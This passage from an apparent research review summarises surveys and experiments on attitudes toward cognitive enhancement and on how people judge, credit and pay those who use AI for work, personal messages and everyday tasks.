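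Readers rated his performance on the pill as less authentic than either unaided performance, including the one in which he failed. But they thought he deserved promotion most if he succeeded without the pill, less if he succeeded with it, and least if he failed without it. A second group of 350 people read a version in which the pill let him work longer without tiring and a lift home let him stay the full ten hours. The extra two hours did not make his success on the pill seem more authentic. People seem to judge both whether the work was really his and whether he deserved the promotion, and the pill hurts him much more on authenticity. The same questions arise about a colleague who lets a chatbot do the project.

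Bard and colleagues surveyed 11,716 people in the United States and ten European countries in early 2016, using online panels with quotas for age, sex and education. Of these, 69% agreed that achievements should come from people's own effort "and not from pills and devices", and 57% agreed that people should be content with their talents and not use artificial means to improve their performance.

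People have long disputed whether a pill differs morally from other kinds of help. *Cognitive Enhancement*, a paper on the field's unanswered questions, reports that some ethicists see nothing special about improving memory with a drug rather than a tutor, while others see a radical break with ordinary self-improvement. Most people's own preferences for the two differ widely. Grinschgl and colleagues ran two laboratory studies in Graz, Austria, in 2023, with 203 and 197 mostly young and well-educated adults. Participants read a description of each method and rated their agreement, from 1 to 6, that they would use it.

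| Method | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Memory training | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| Neurofeedback (learning to control one's brain activity from live readings) | 4.23 | 4.20 |
| Brain-training games | 4.20 | 4.47 |
| Weak electric current through the scalp | 3.37 | 3.48 |
| Drugs | 3.11 | 3.10 |
| Gene editing | 2.62 | not asked |
| Brain implant | 2.31 | 2.43 |

Every method that requires practice scored above the midpoint of 3.5, and every method that does the work for the user scored below it. The average gap in the first study was about one and a half standard deviations, which is unusually large for psychology. Personality and intelligence were poor predictors of which methods a person would accept. Interest in science fiction was the most consistent predictor, though a modest one.

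However, the training methods are also the safe ones. In the second study, participants explained each choice in their own words, giving 1,182 answers. Of the reasons for refusing drugs, electric current or implants, 45% concerned health and 35% concerned safety, such as losing control or exposing personal data. Only 8% were that the gain would not really be their own, and 5% that it would be unnatural. When people refused training, they usually complained that it took too much effort. People may therefore care more about merit when they judge somebody else's success, as with the engineer, and more about safety when they imagine taking the pill themselves.

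Fitz and colleagues found another sign that people judge brain training differently from other memory enhancements. They asked 1,219 people to imagine being a paralegal with a disappointing bonus, and told some of them that their co-workers were already enhancing their memories and had earned full bonuses. Those who were told this found the pressure significantly more bothersome when the co-workers used pills or electric current, but not when they used brain-training software.

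### People who would refuse at any benefit

Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Human Enhancement Technologies*, ran the most detailed recent experiment, with 5,556 US adults in October 2025. The sample closely matches the census on age, sex, race, education and region, but its members came from a commercial survey panel. Each respondent read about one technology with randomly assigned features. It targeted ageing skin, resistance to chest infections, or memory and concentration, which the researchers call "productivity". It was an implant, a gene edit that affects only the patient, or a gene edit that passes to her children. It either restored a typical level of function or went beyond it. It carried a 1% chance of side effects, either mild, such as nausea, or severe, such as neurological damage.

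About 53% of respondents said they would adopt the technology if they could get it today. Willingness was 58% for health, 51% for memory and concentration, and 48% for skin. Severe side effects lowered willingness by 5.2 percentage points, and presenting the technology as an enhancement lowered it by 5.5. People were slightly more willing to have their genes edited than to have an implant.

The 53% figure reflects fairly unsettled opinions. A third of the respondents had never heard of human enhancement technologies, and another third had heard of them but knew little. Respondents were less willing to adopt the technologies if they answered general questions about the social and ethical consequences before reading their scenario. The effects of the individual features held whether or not people answered those questions first.

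Immordino and colleagues attribute the 5.5-point drop to framing, since the technology stays the same, but the two versions also offer different benefits. In the memory scenarios, the restorative version repaired damage from injury or disability, while the enhancing version lifted people above the norm. Someone weighing costs and benefits could well accept a 1% risk to recover from a brain injury but decline it for a slightly sharper memory. The result fits a moral distinction between restoring and enhancing, but it also fits the fact that repair is usually worth more. According to Immordino and colleagues, polls by the Pew Research Center and others found more support for gene editing as therapy than as enhancement, and those results are open to the same two explanations.

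Another question gives better evidence that some people object on principle. The researchers asked people who declined a health or productivity technology what would change their minds. Respondents could name a number of extra healthy years of life (up to ten) or a pay rise (up to a doubling of salary), or say that they would not adopt the technology whatever the benefit. About 28% of everyone who read those scenarios refused whatever the benefit (33% for memory and concentration, 22% for health). Presenting the technology as an enhancement raised this refusal by 8.2 points, and severe side effects raised it by 3.5. If people refused mainly because of danger, the side effects should have mattered more.

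The 28% is probably an upper limit on principled refusal, though, because ticking a box is easier than working out how large a pay rise would justify brain surgery. Asked to explain in their own words, 26% of never-adopters mentioned moral boundaries, human nature or religion, more than five times the share among adopters, but 18% mentioned safety. On a checklist of ethical concerns, 48% of never-adopters chose playing God or crossing religious boundaries, but so did 28% of the people who said they would have the implant.

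Refusal can also be much higher. In a German study of university students that Bard and colleagues cite, two in three said they would not use cognition-enhancing drugs under any circumstances. In *Researchers’ Ethical Concerns About Using Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Enhancement*, 43% of the researchers interviewed also had ethical doubts about using implanted electrodes for enhancement, even if the risks were as low as possible. One of them was more comfortable with improving cognition than with "changing who someone is".

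### What people would buy and what rules they want

Few people who would refuse an enhancement for themselves want to ban it for everyone else. Immordino and colleagues asked how strictly the law should control the technology, on a scale from 0 (fully legal and unregulated) to 10 (a total ban). Of the respondents, 44% chose strict regulation, with requirements such as clinical trials and ethical oversight, and 32% chose moderate regulation. About 3% wanted no regulation and 6% wanted a ban. Even among people who would never adopt the technology, however large the benefit, only about 13% wanted a ban.

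Immordino and colleagues estimated how each feature of a technology changed people's willingness to adopt it, the regulation they wanted and their ethical concern. They found a mismatch between what makes a technology attractive to buyers and what makes it acceptable to citizens, which they call the "demand–governance wedge". Economists often implicitly assume there is no such mismatch when they use private demand to guide policy. They reason that if people are willing to buy something, it must be worth having, and the government need only tax or regulate any harm to third parties.

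| Change in the technology | Would adopt (percentage points) | Regulation wanted (0–10) | Ethical concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves health rather than skin | +10.4 | +0.16 | +0.07 |
| Improves memory and concentration rather than skin | +5.2 | −1.05 | +0.53 |
| Inheritable gene edit rather than implant | +3.2 | +0.15 | +0.32 |
| Severe rather than mild side effects | −5.2 | +0.22 | +0.25 |
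| Enhances rather than restores | −5.5 | +0.16 | +0.24 |

Fewer people wanted a brain technology, and people wanted tighter control of it, when it had severe side effects or was used for enhancement. People were slightly more willing to have a gene edit that passes to children than an implant, but the edit troubled them more and they wanted somewhat stricter rules for it. This may be because parents can want an advantage for their own family and still worry about every family buying one.

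Of the three uses, the technology for memory and concentration aroused the most ethical concern but by far the least support for regulation. Most of the other effects on support for regulation are less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so the evidence for a gap between concern and support for regulation comes largely from this result. Immordino and colleagues explain it by the kind of concern involved. Compared with people who read about skin, those who read about memory and concentration agreed more strongly that it would be unfair if only those who could pay benefited, and that the technology would make it harder to rise in society. Longer safety trials would not address a worry that rich students will buy better memories, but making the technology cheaper might.

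That explanation seems incomplete, because the health technology increased the same worry about unfair access by almost as much, yet people wanted slightly more regulation of it. Perhaps a memory implant seems to need less regulation because it sounds less like medicine, but the experiment does not test this. People favoured subsidies more, and taxes on users less, for memory and concentration than for skin. But neither policy was popular for a restorative implant with mild side effects, with estimated agreement of about 4.8 out of 10 for taxing users and 4.7 for subsidies.

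European surveys show a similar gap between interest in enhancement and support for regulating it. In the 2016 survey by Bard and colleagues, 46% could imagine neuroenhancement opening up "fascinating new opportunities", while 74% thought it essential that public authorities oversee and control it. Only 43% thought a safe enhancer should be available as a consumer product, and 76% thought nobody should ever use one on children. Answers to broader questions had been more favourable. In 2004, across a largely overlapping set of countries, an average of 53% approved of medicines to improve the memory of healthy people and 23% disapproved. Neither that question nor a 2010 poll with favourable results mentioned effort, children or pressure to keep up.

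### Are these judgments just bias?

Caviola, Mannino and colleagues (2014), in *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement*, argue that well-known biases cause some of the opposition to cognitive enhancement. People tend to prefer things as they are, which may be why some countries once banned coffee. They feel losses more strongly than equal gains. They judge harm from action more harshly than harm from inaction, as when parents refuse a vaccine that is much safer than the disease. They also assume that natural things are better than artificial ones. Other biases favour enhancement. People underestimate risks to themselves, and users may play down health warnings to justify their habit. But Caviola and colleagues count more biases against enhancement than for it, and conclude that public attitudes are probably too negative.

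The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the Reversal Test in 2006. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad for people to have better memories. If she doesn't want them to have worse memories either, she must believe that the present level happens to be about the best one, and she should explain why.

The main reply, from Fitz and colleagues, is that the public's judgments change only for relevant reasons. Readers of the exam story changed their view of its fairness when both the money and the effort were honest. Changing Susan to Steven made no difference to whether people thought the pill was worth the risk. These groups were small, but Bard and colleagues also found that the sex of their characters made no difference in a far larger sample.

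Neither side has settled the matter. Caviola and colleagues offer no data of their own, and listing more biases on one side does not show that those biases outweigh the ones on the other. They also grant that bias does not refute any particular argument. They assume that the public is strongly negative, which is hard to reconcile with an experiment in which half of Americans would adopt the technology and 6% would ban it.

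Judgments can respond to reasons and still be biased. Fitz and colleagues suspected that people see restoration as avoiding a loss and enhancement as making a gain, and tested this on 161 people. In the enhancement story, 84% thought the pill gave Susan the chance to gain something, compared with 69% in the restoration story. Loss aversion could explain some of the preference for restoration, but probably not all of it, because most readers saw a gain in both stories. *Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement* (Schelle, Faulmüller and colleagues, 2014), a review of 40 studies, reports that people also object more to artificial substances than to natural ones.

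The Reversal Test also misses one of the most common objections. It only compares having more memory with having less, while many people object to the way of getting it. Someone who refuses a pill but would happily do memory training does not object to having a better memory. Her objection might still be mistaken, but a preference for the status quo does not explain it. Caviola and colleagues suggest a more direct experiment, in which people think through the Reversal Test and then give their opinion again. If many changed their minds, the case that they had been biased would be much stronger.

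Schelle and colleagues found that people who don't use cognitive enhancers are consistently more concerned about their safety and fairness than people who do. Similarly, people who never use AI at work worry more about cognitive dependency than daily users do. In both cases, it is unclear whether the use or the lack of worry comes first.

### Why augmentation is not welcome as such

About half of Americans would decline the technology they were asked about, so augmenting a person is not enough to make a technology acceptable. People also consider whether the person needs it, what risks she takes, and whether she still has to work for the result.

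Need and effectiveness have a small effect on people's willingness to use enhancers. Bard and colleagues told each participant about an employee and a student who decide to try an enhancer, and asked whether the participant would make the same choice. People were more willing when the character was failing rather than doing well, and when the enhancer promised a 50% improvement rather than 10%. Each change shifted the average by about 0.3 points on an 11-point scale. All the experimental changes together explained only about 0.5% of the variation in answers.

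People's general outlook explained much more. Bard and colleagues could account for more than a quarter of the differences after adding age, sex, education and two measures of outlook (concern to protect society and openness to individual enhancement). Some of that is to be expected, because people answered the general questions just after reading the stories, and several of those questions were about enhancement itself.

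The same person can also hold views that seem to conflict. In that survey, 68% agreed that it is human nature to try to overcome the limits of body and mind, and 69% agreed that achievement should come from effort and not from pills and devices. So at least 37% must have agreed with both. Someone may admire a person for learning Greek at seventy but think much less of a chip that supplies the vocabulary.

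## How do people judge someone who lets AI do the thinking?

People tend to think less of someone who used AI for her work than of someone who did the same work alone. They rate her as lazier and less competent, give her less credit and pay her less, and the gap usually grows with the share of the work she hands over. Researchers have traced these reactions to how much effort she seems to have made, whether the work still seems to be hers, how much credit she deserves, and what handing it over suggests about how much she cares. Effort also mattered in judgments of study pills, but a student who uses a chatbot, unlike one who takes a pill, may not be doing her own thinking.

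### How the work feels to the person who did it

Zong and Lyu (2026), in *Does AI-assisted labor change how earnings are spent?*, compared augmentation with substitution. They had 179 people, mostly young women studying economics or management in Harbin, China, write one-line advertising headlines for three products. Participants were randomly assigned to three groups. One group wrote the headlines unaided. Another typed in three keywords, picked one of three AI suggestions and could edit it freely. The third clicked a button and submitted whatever the AI wrote.

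| Average answer | Manual | Augmented | Substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt ownership of the headlines | 6.01 | 4.99 | 2.65 |
| Felt effort | 5.62 | 5.18 | 3.02 |
| How earned the payment felt (1 to 7) | 6.05 | 4.83 | 2.83 |
| Own share of the contribution | 78% | 58% | 31% |

Compared with no AI, AI suggestions lowered people's sense of effort by 0.44 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Full substitution lowered it by another 2.16 points. People's sense of ownership fell by 1.02 points with suggestions and by another 2.34 with substitution. Even so, people who had only clicked a button estimated their own contribution at 31% on average.

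The gaps may be a little exaggerated, because the screen showed a badge about authorship after each headline, so participants in the substituted group were partly repeating what the experiment had told them.

Zong and Lyu also tested whether people treat money differently when AI did the work. People often spend windfalls more freely than earnings, so someone who let AI write her headlines might gamble more of the fee. Every participant earned 10 yuan (about one euro) and could invest any part of it in a lottery with a 50% chance of returning two and a half times the stake and a 50% chance of returning nothing. The manual group invested 5.39 yuan on average, the augmented group 5.72 and the substituted group 5.80, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. The groups also did not differ reliably in how many chose a drinks voucher over phone credit.

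The sample was large enough to rule out a medium-sized effect on investment but not a small one. Also, only 39% of the people who wrote their own headlines classed the money as earned through their own effort, perhaps because everyone got the same flat fee. This weakened the test by leaving little room for AI to reduce people's sense of having earned the money.

Creative work may be more personal than advertising headlines. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) reports three experiments with 651 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants felt that their AI-assisted creative work was less authentic and less connected to who they are than work they had made without AI. They also reported less enjoyment and more guilt, shame and disgust. The authenticity gap was associated with a feeling that the AI-assisted work contained less of their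 love, even after Carson and colleagues controlled for differences in effort, uniqueness and quality. This correlation doesn't establish which feeling comes first. Someone who feels that a poem isn't hers may conclude that she put little love into it.

### Credit, blame and pay

Other people give AI users less credit as well, but they consider where the AI got its material. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) asked 1,802 people in four countries about Robin, a fictional character who publishes a blog post after skimming it. Depending on the version, Robin writes the post by hand with information from the internet, gets it from a standard LLM such as ChatGPT, or gets it from an LLM trained on Robin's own earlier writing. The post turns out to be full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit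 or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

When the post was useful, Robin lost the following amounts of credit compared with writing it by hand:

| Country | Standard LLM | LLM trained on Robin's writing |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 18.5 | 4.2 |
| United States | 24.7 | 7.2 |
| China | 11.8 | 6.7 |

A programming error spoiled the no-AI version in Singapore, but participants there gave Robin 17.6 points more credit for using the personalised LLM than the standard one. Robin also got reliably more credit for using the personalised LLM in the United Kingdom and the United States. In China the difference was only about five points and could be due to chance. The losses in the right-hand column could also be due to chance, but all three are in the same direction, so people may still lose a little credit even when the AI is trained on their own work.

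Robin does equally little work with either LLM on this occasion, so current effort can't explain the difference in credit. Participants seem to have rewarded the work Robin did earlier, which the personalised LLM draws on. One American said of the standard LLM that there was "little thought or skill that originated from Robin". People may therefore accept AI doing much of someone's thinking if it draws on that person's own earlier thinking.

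Someone who lets a chatbot write for her risks losing credit for a good result while still getting all the blame for a bad one. When the post contained disinformation, participants in the United States and China blamed Robin about as much whether or not an LLM had written it. British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using either kind of LLM.

The way people describe the AI also affects who gets the credit. In an experiment reported in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020), participants read about an artwork similar to a portrait that was made with a machine-learning algorithm and sold at Christie's in 2018 for $432,500. Some read that a human artist had used the AI as a tool, and others read about the AI as if it were an artist itself. The second group held the human artist less responsible, and held the AI and the technologist who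 had developed it more responsible. When dividing $400,000 of prize money or fines, they also assigned less to the artist and more to the technologist.

In the experiment on journalists' language described earlier, human-like wording hardly changed what readers thought of AI in general. Wording probably affects credit more easily because calling AI a "tool" or an "artist" also implies how much the human did. A company that markets its product as an agent or a digital colleague may lead people to give its customers less credit for what they make with it.

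People who get less credit because they use AI may also be paid less. In one experiment in *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025), participants imagined hiring a graphic designer for a job of about an hour. They offered $47 on average when AI wasn't mentioned and $33 when the designer was going to use it. Kim and colleagues found the same tendency in all 11 of their studies, which had 3,846 participants in total. In two further studies, participants who read about an AI-assisted designer thought the designer deserved less credit, and this accounted for much of the lower pay.

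People also gave less real money to workers whose posts were labelled as AI-assisted. Kim and colleagues took four social media posts by gig workers, labelled two at random as AI-assisted, and asked 140 people to divide a $1 bonus among the four workers. The two workers with the AI label received 35 cents between them, and the other two 65 cents. Because the labels were random, the quality of the posts can't explain the gap.

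Paying workers less when they use AI is sometimes reasonable, since an employer who paid for the tools might fairly keep some of the gain. In one scenario, an owner's five employees became slightly more productive over the year, and participants decided whether to raise their pay. When nobody mentioned AI, 79% of participants said they would, but only 52% did when the gain came mainly from AI tools the owner had provided.

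### Competence and laziness at work

Workers expect other people to judge them for using AI, and they are right. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people, which found that AI users both expect and receive lower ratings for competence and motivation. In the first experiment, described in Dolan's *People who use AI may pay a social price* (2025), people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to see them as lazier and less competent, and were less willing to tell anyone they had used the tool. This may help explain why some workers hide their use of AI.

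In the second experiment, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who got help from AI, got help from a colleague or got no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than either of the other groups. The employee's gender, age and job made no difference. In a poster on the project, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) attribute the ratings to the fact that AI reduces the effort and ability a person needs to get a result. An observer who sees a good report from an AI user can't tell how much of either went into it, and tends to assume it was little.

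Readers in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) saw a note saying what share of a text AI had written. Many called the writer lazy, and their comments grew harsher as the share rose. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* links suspicion of AI users to less willingness among colleagues to help them in competitive workplaces.

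The penalty for using AI shrinks when the judge uses it too. In Reif and colleagues' hiring experiment, 1,718 people chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did, knowing that their own pay depended on the chosen candidate's performance. Those who did not use AI tended to pick the non-user, while frequent users were more likely to pick the daily user.

The penalty also shrinks when AI clearly suits the task. In the last experiment, 1,006 people judged candidates for manual work, such as taking notes by hand, or for digital work, such as sending personalised emails. AI users were at a disadvantage for the manual work. For the digital work, participants thought them a slightly better fit than people who didn't use AI.

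All these participants were judging strangers, and Reif told Dolan that the penalty might be weaker when the judge already knows the employee works hard. Experiments in which engineers review each other's code are somewhat closer to real work, but so far those participants have also been judging strangers.

Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, asked 1,026 engineers to evaluate the same piece of Python code, which another engineer had supposedly written with or without AI. Engineers who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and for older workers.

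Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) add in *Where AI Use Is Normalized* that the engineers worked for a large Chinese technology company where 41% had adopted AI. Almost all of the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted it, who marked AI-assisted authors down by 0.46 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Reviewers who had adopted AI marked them down by only 0.02.

Butler and colleagues then ran a similar test with 447 engineers at Microsoft in the autumn of 2025, when 98% of them used AI to generate code at least occasionally. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and use of AI. The AI label made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or its author, and the study was precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one in China. A junior job title did lower the ratings, even though the code was the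 same, so the engineers were not simply ignoring the labels.

The Microsoft result is somewhat uncertain because the label was a line in the short note accompanying the code, and Butler and colleagues did not check whether every reviewer noticed it. At least some did, since reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 written comments on labeled code and in 7 of 236 on unlabeled code. Microsoft also sells AI coding tools, which makes its engineers unusually friendly to AI. At both companies, people chose whether to use AI, so the studies can't show that using it made reviewers more tolerant.

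### Messages that are supposed to show care

People judge AI users most harshly when the task is personal. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six studies in which 3,935 British participants judged people who had used AI for a wide range of tasks. Participants saw people who used AI for love letters, apologies and wedding vows as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier. They were far less critical of people who used it to write code or organise a schedule.

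The penalty for personal messages persisted even when the user finished the task herself, had good reasons for using AI and was honest about it. Collins reports in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* that good writing did not remove it either. Claessens and colleagues attribute the difference between personal and practical tasks to what people infer from effort. Few people mind if a friend saves time on a timetable, but if he saves time on an apology, they may suspect that he doesn't mean it, because taking trouble is part of the point of an apology.

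In Reif and colleagues' last experiment, though, AI users seemed a good fit for writing personalised emails. A business email may include the customer's name without being personal, so the customer expects accuracy and politeness rather than personal attention. People probably judge an AI user by whether her own attention is part of what others are supposed to receive, not by whether the task involves other people.

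In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) suggest that a note about AI help makes a message less revealing about its sender more than it makes the sender look bad. In their study, 280 people each read a message about a neighbourhood event from John, a fictional friend. John thanked the reader, apologised, bragged or shifted the blame. Half of the participants also saw a note that AI had helped to write parts of the message. All participants then rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

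| Message | No AI note | AI note |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The AI note made John seem clearly less warm when he apologised or said thank you, but not when he bragged or blamed the reader. In those two cases his warmth rating rose, if anything, though the rise could have been due to chance. If readers simply disapproved of using AI, he should have seemed less warm in all four cases, and his rating when he bragged had plenty of room to fall. The note also lowered his competence rating across the messages as a whole, from 4.70 to 4.09. When Khadpe and colleagues asked why John had used AI, most participants said he had needed help finding the right words, and few blamed laziness or a lack of concern.

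Some people see AI help as a sign of care. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) reports that most interview participants thought a partner who asked AI for advice on communicating with them was making a real effort. One was close to tears when she discovered that her mother had asked a chatbot how to talk to her. A minority found such use insincere, even though everyone interviewed had asked AI for similar advice. The mother used AI to prepare for a conversation, which is closer to augmentation than asking it for a finished letter would be.

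### Moral judgment or a sensible guess?

When a reviewer gives an AI-assisted engineer a low rating, the rating alone doesn't show whether she doubts that the engineer could have written the code without AI, thinks the engineer doesn't deserve the credit, or believes the engineer broke an unwritten rule about doing one's own work.

Most of these experiments show every participant the same piece of work, so lower ratings for AI users can't be a response to AI doing the job badly. But the design doesn't show whether those ratings reflect a guess about ability or a moral judgment, because the same code is weaker evidence of skill if AI may have written it. A manager who needs someone to repair a system when the AI is down has good reason to be less sure of a person who may have relied on AI.

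Much of the evidence on competence fits the idea that people are guessing at someone's ability from their AI use. In Reif and colleagues' experiments, the penalty vanished when AI suited the job, and it isn't obvious that a moral objection to using AI would vanish too. The penalty was also absent among the Microsoft engineers, nearly all of whom used AI. *Inspired or entitled?* points out that as AI tools become standard, knowing that someone uses them reveals less about that person.

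People's guesses about someone who uses AI are not always accurate. In the hiring experiment, frequent AI users and non-users tended to prefer opposite candidates even though both groups had money at stake, so at least one group was guessing badly or favouring people like themselves. The extra penalty for women and older engineers is also suspect. If AI makes code less informative about its author's ability, reviewers may rely more on their existing assumptions about the author, including stereotypes.

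The best evidence for a moral reaction comes from an experiment in which ability hardly mattered. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, paid people to count emojis in five pictures. Some could click a button to see an LLM's answer, which was always correct. Then 491 British adults learned how many of the five answers a worker had looked up, and could give up some of their own money, with nothing to gain, to destroy the worker's bonus. Every worker they judged had a perfect score.

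| Answers taken from the LLM | Share of the worker's bonus destroyed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 5 | 36% |

The participants were not going to work with these people, so they had no practical reason to care whether the workers could count emojis. They were presumably punishing what they saw as an unearned reward, even though the experimenters had offered the workers the button. Punishment rose fairly steadily with each answer, without a sudden jump at full reliance. It rose less steeply among people who regularly used LLMs, which suggests that familiarity softens moral reactions as well as guesses.

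The 36% average is slightly misleading, because a harsher minority must have pulled it up. Half of the participants destroyed a fifth or less of the bonus of a worker who had used the LLM every time. Even workers who had no access to an LLM lost about 10%, so some people destroyed bonuses for no apparent reason. Counting emojis is also an odd job, because effort is almost the only thing anyone could reward. People might be less troubled by a shortcut in work that has some other purpose.

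Comparisons with human help also suggest that people aren't only guessing about ability, but they are harder to interpret. If people were only guessing about ability, they should also penalize a designer who needed a colleague's help. In one of Kim and colleagues' studies, participants offered $48.60 to a designer working alone, $35.30 to one helped by AI and $53.60 to one helped by another designer. However, participants may have meant the extra $5 for the second designer. Reif and colleagues' employee ratings avoid that problem and also showed a penalty for help from AI but not from a colleague. That difference could still reflect guesses about ability if people assume that an AI does the whole task while a colleague only gives advice.

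Better experiments could separate guesses about ability from moral judgments by telling participants that an engineer who used AI had recently written equally good code under supervision without it. Participants should then stop doubting her ability, but they might still think she deserves less credit for the code she wrote with AI. Reif's question about an employee with a long reputation for hard work would be a natural version of this test.

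These explanations predict different reactions to better AI. People who think it unfair to take credit for a machine's work have no reason to change their minds when the machine improves. But people who are guessing at the user's ability may become harsher, because the more an AI can do by itself, the less they can tell about the user from a good result.

For personal messages, researchers could vary the time a person spends independently of whether he uses AI. One groom might write his vows alone in ten minutes, and another might spend two evenings on his with a chatbot. If guests think the second groom cares more, they were treating AI use as a sign of low effort. If they still prefer the ten-minute vows, they object to something else, perhaps that the words are not entirely the groom's own.

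## Which thinking tasks do people want to keep, share or hand over?

People are most willing to hand AI their scheduling, record-keeping and travel arrangements, and least willing to hand over original writing and design, emotional support, and decisions about other people's lives. For most tasks in between, they want AI to do part of the work. Nearly all the evidence comes from the United States, and most of it records what people say they would want from AI they have not tried.

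### What workers would automate

Shao and colleagues asked 1,500 US workers about tasks in their own jobs. Each worker first talked through a normal workday and how they pictured using AI, then rated only tasks they had done before. For each task, they rated their worry about losing the job and their enjoyment of the work, then how much they would want an AI to do it for them, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

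Shao and colleagues chose this order so that workers would think about the drawbacks before answering. The average answer was still above 3 ("moderately") for 46.1% of the 844 tasks, which they count as a positive attitude to automation. That cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, because four of the five answers express some wish for automation. Workers were lukewarm about most tasks, with about 7% averaging 4 or more and about 6% averaging 2 or less.

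Workers who wanted at least moderate automation of a task could tick several reasons. In 69% of these answers, they wanted to free up time for higher-value work, and in 47% they expected better quality. They called the task repetitive or tedious in 47% of answers, but stressful or mentally draining in only 26%.

The table shows some of the tasks with the highest and lowest averages.

| Occupation and task | Average wish for automation (1 to 5) |
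|---|---|
| Tax preparers: schedule appointments with clients | 5.00 |
| Payroll clerks: correct earlier pay errors | 4.60 |
| Statisticians: report results, with graphs and tables | 4.50 |
| Logistics analysts: use analytic methods to understand or predict operations | 4.33 |
| Graphic designers: create designs and sample layouts | 1.78 |
| Accountants: prepare or analyse financial records | 1.75 |
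| Librarians: classify and catalogue books | 1.67 |
| Editors: write stories, articles or newsletters | 1.60 |
| Ticket agents: trace customers' lost baggage | 1.50 |

Statisticians were happy for AI to write up their results, while ticket agents wanted to keep tracing lost bags themselves, so workers were not simply handing over the easy tasks and keeping the hard ones.

The ranking of individual tasks is shaky, though. Each task received at most about eight ratings on average, and once Shao and colleagues had adjusted for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks accounted for only about 5% of the remaining variation in ratings. By a standard formula, only about 30% of the variation in eight-person averages would then reflect the tasks, and the rest would reflect who happened to rate them. When they repeated the analysis on 238 tasks with clearer ratings, the task accounted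 for about 40% of the variation and the overall picture hardly changed. But they picked those tasks partly because workers agreed about them, which would by itself raise that percentage.

Averages over many tasks are safer. In arts, design and media, only 17% of tasks scored above 3, compared with 46% overall.

### Where workers want more say than experts think necessary

Shao and colleagues also asked workers how much they would need to collaborate with the AI, on the Human Agency Scale from H1 (no human involvement) to H5 (essential human involvement). H3, equal partnership, was the most common level in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only occupation in which H5 was most common.

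Then 52 AI researchers and practitioners rated how much human involvement each task would require with the AI of early 2025. Workers and experts chose the same level for 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5% and a lower one for 25.6%. Some of this disagreement must be noise, since the experts agreed only moderately with one another, but noise alone is unlikely to explain why workers chose a higher level nearly twice as often as a lower one.

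One of the widest gaps between workers and experts was for financial examiners, who check that banks and similar firms follow the law. The examiners mostly wanted H4, while the experts mostly chose H1. Lawyers mostly wanted H3 and the experts chose H2. Aerospace engineers, by contrast, preferred H3 where the experts thought H5 necessary. The experts also put mathematicians at H5, but advances in AI have since made that judgement out of date. If workers' wishes have not changed since 2025, the overall gap has probably grown.

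Part of the gap may be a disagreement about facts, since the question was about what a task *needs*. Workers may have underrated AI, or the experts, working from a one-line description, may have missed parts of the job that workers know well. The tasks that workers placed at H5 stood out for how much they depend on communicating with other people, which a one-line description can easily leave out.

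In the interviews, 28% of workers voiced a fear or negative feeling when they described how they pictured using AI. Of these, 45% doubted that AI was accurate or reliable, 23% feared losing their job, and 16% said that AI lacks human qualities. Among all workers, about 13% raised reliability and about 5% raised human qualities. Objections to AI's performance were therefore more common than objections to its lack of human qualities, at least among those that people raised unprompted.

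A refusal to use AI can sound like a matter of principle when it depends partly on how well AI performs. One art director, who said "I would never use AI to like replace artists", would also never let it do their brainstorming. But they refused the brainstorming because AI is "very poorly performing on those type of tasks", so a better tool might change that answer.

### Handing over everyday tasks

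Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked similar questions about life outside work as well. Between April and July 2026 they surveyed 289 US adults about 45 uses of AI agents, such as booking travel, keeping track of medication or writing a journal, across nine areas of life. Each person judged one randomly chosen use from each area. They rated how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

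| Area of life | Average amount wanted (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Workplace | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

On average, people wanted AI to do close to "a moderate amount" in eight of the nine areas, whose ratings were within half a point of one another. The exception was mental health, where 32% wanted AI to do none of the task, compared with 16% across all areas. Personal finance was among the eight, but opinions on it were split. It had the second-highest share of people who wanted AI to do nothing (19%) and the third-highest share who wanted it to do everything (17%).

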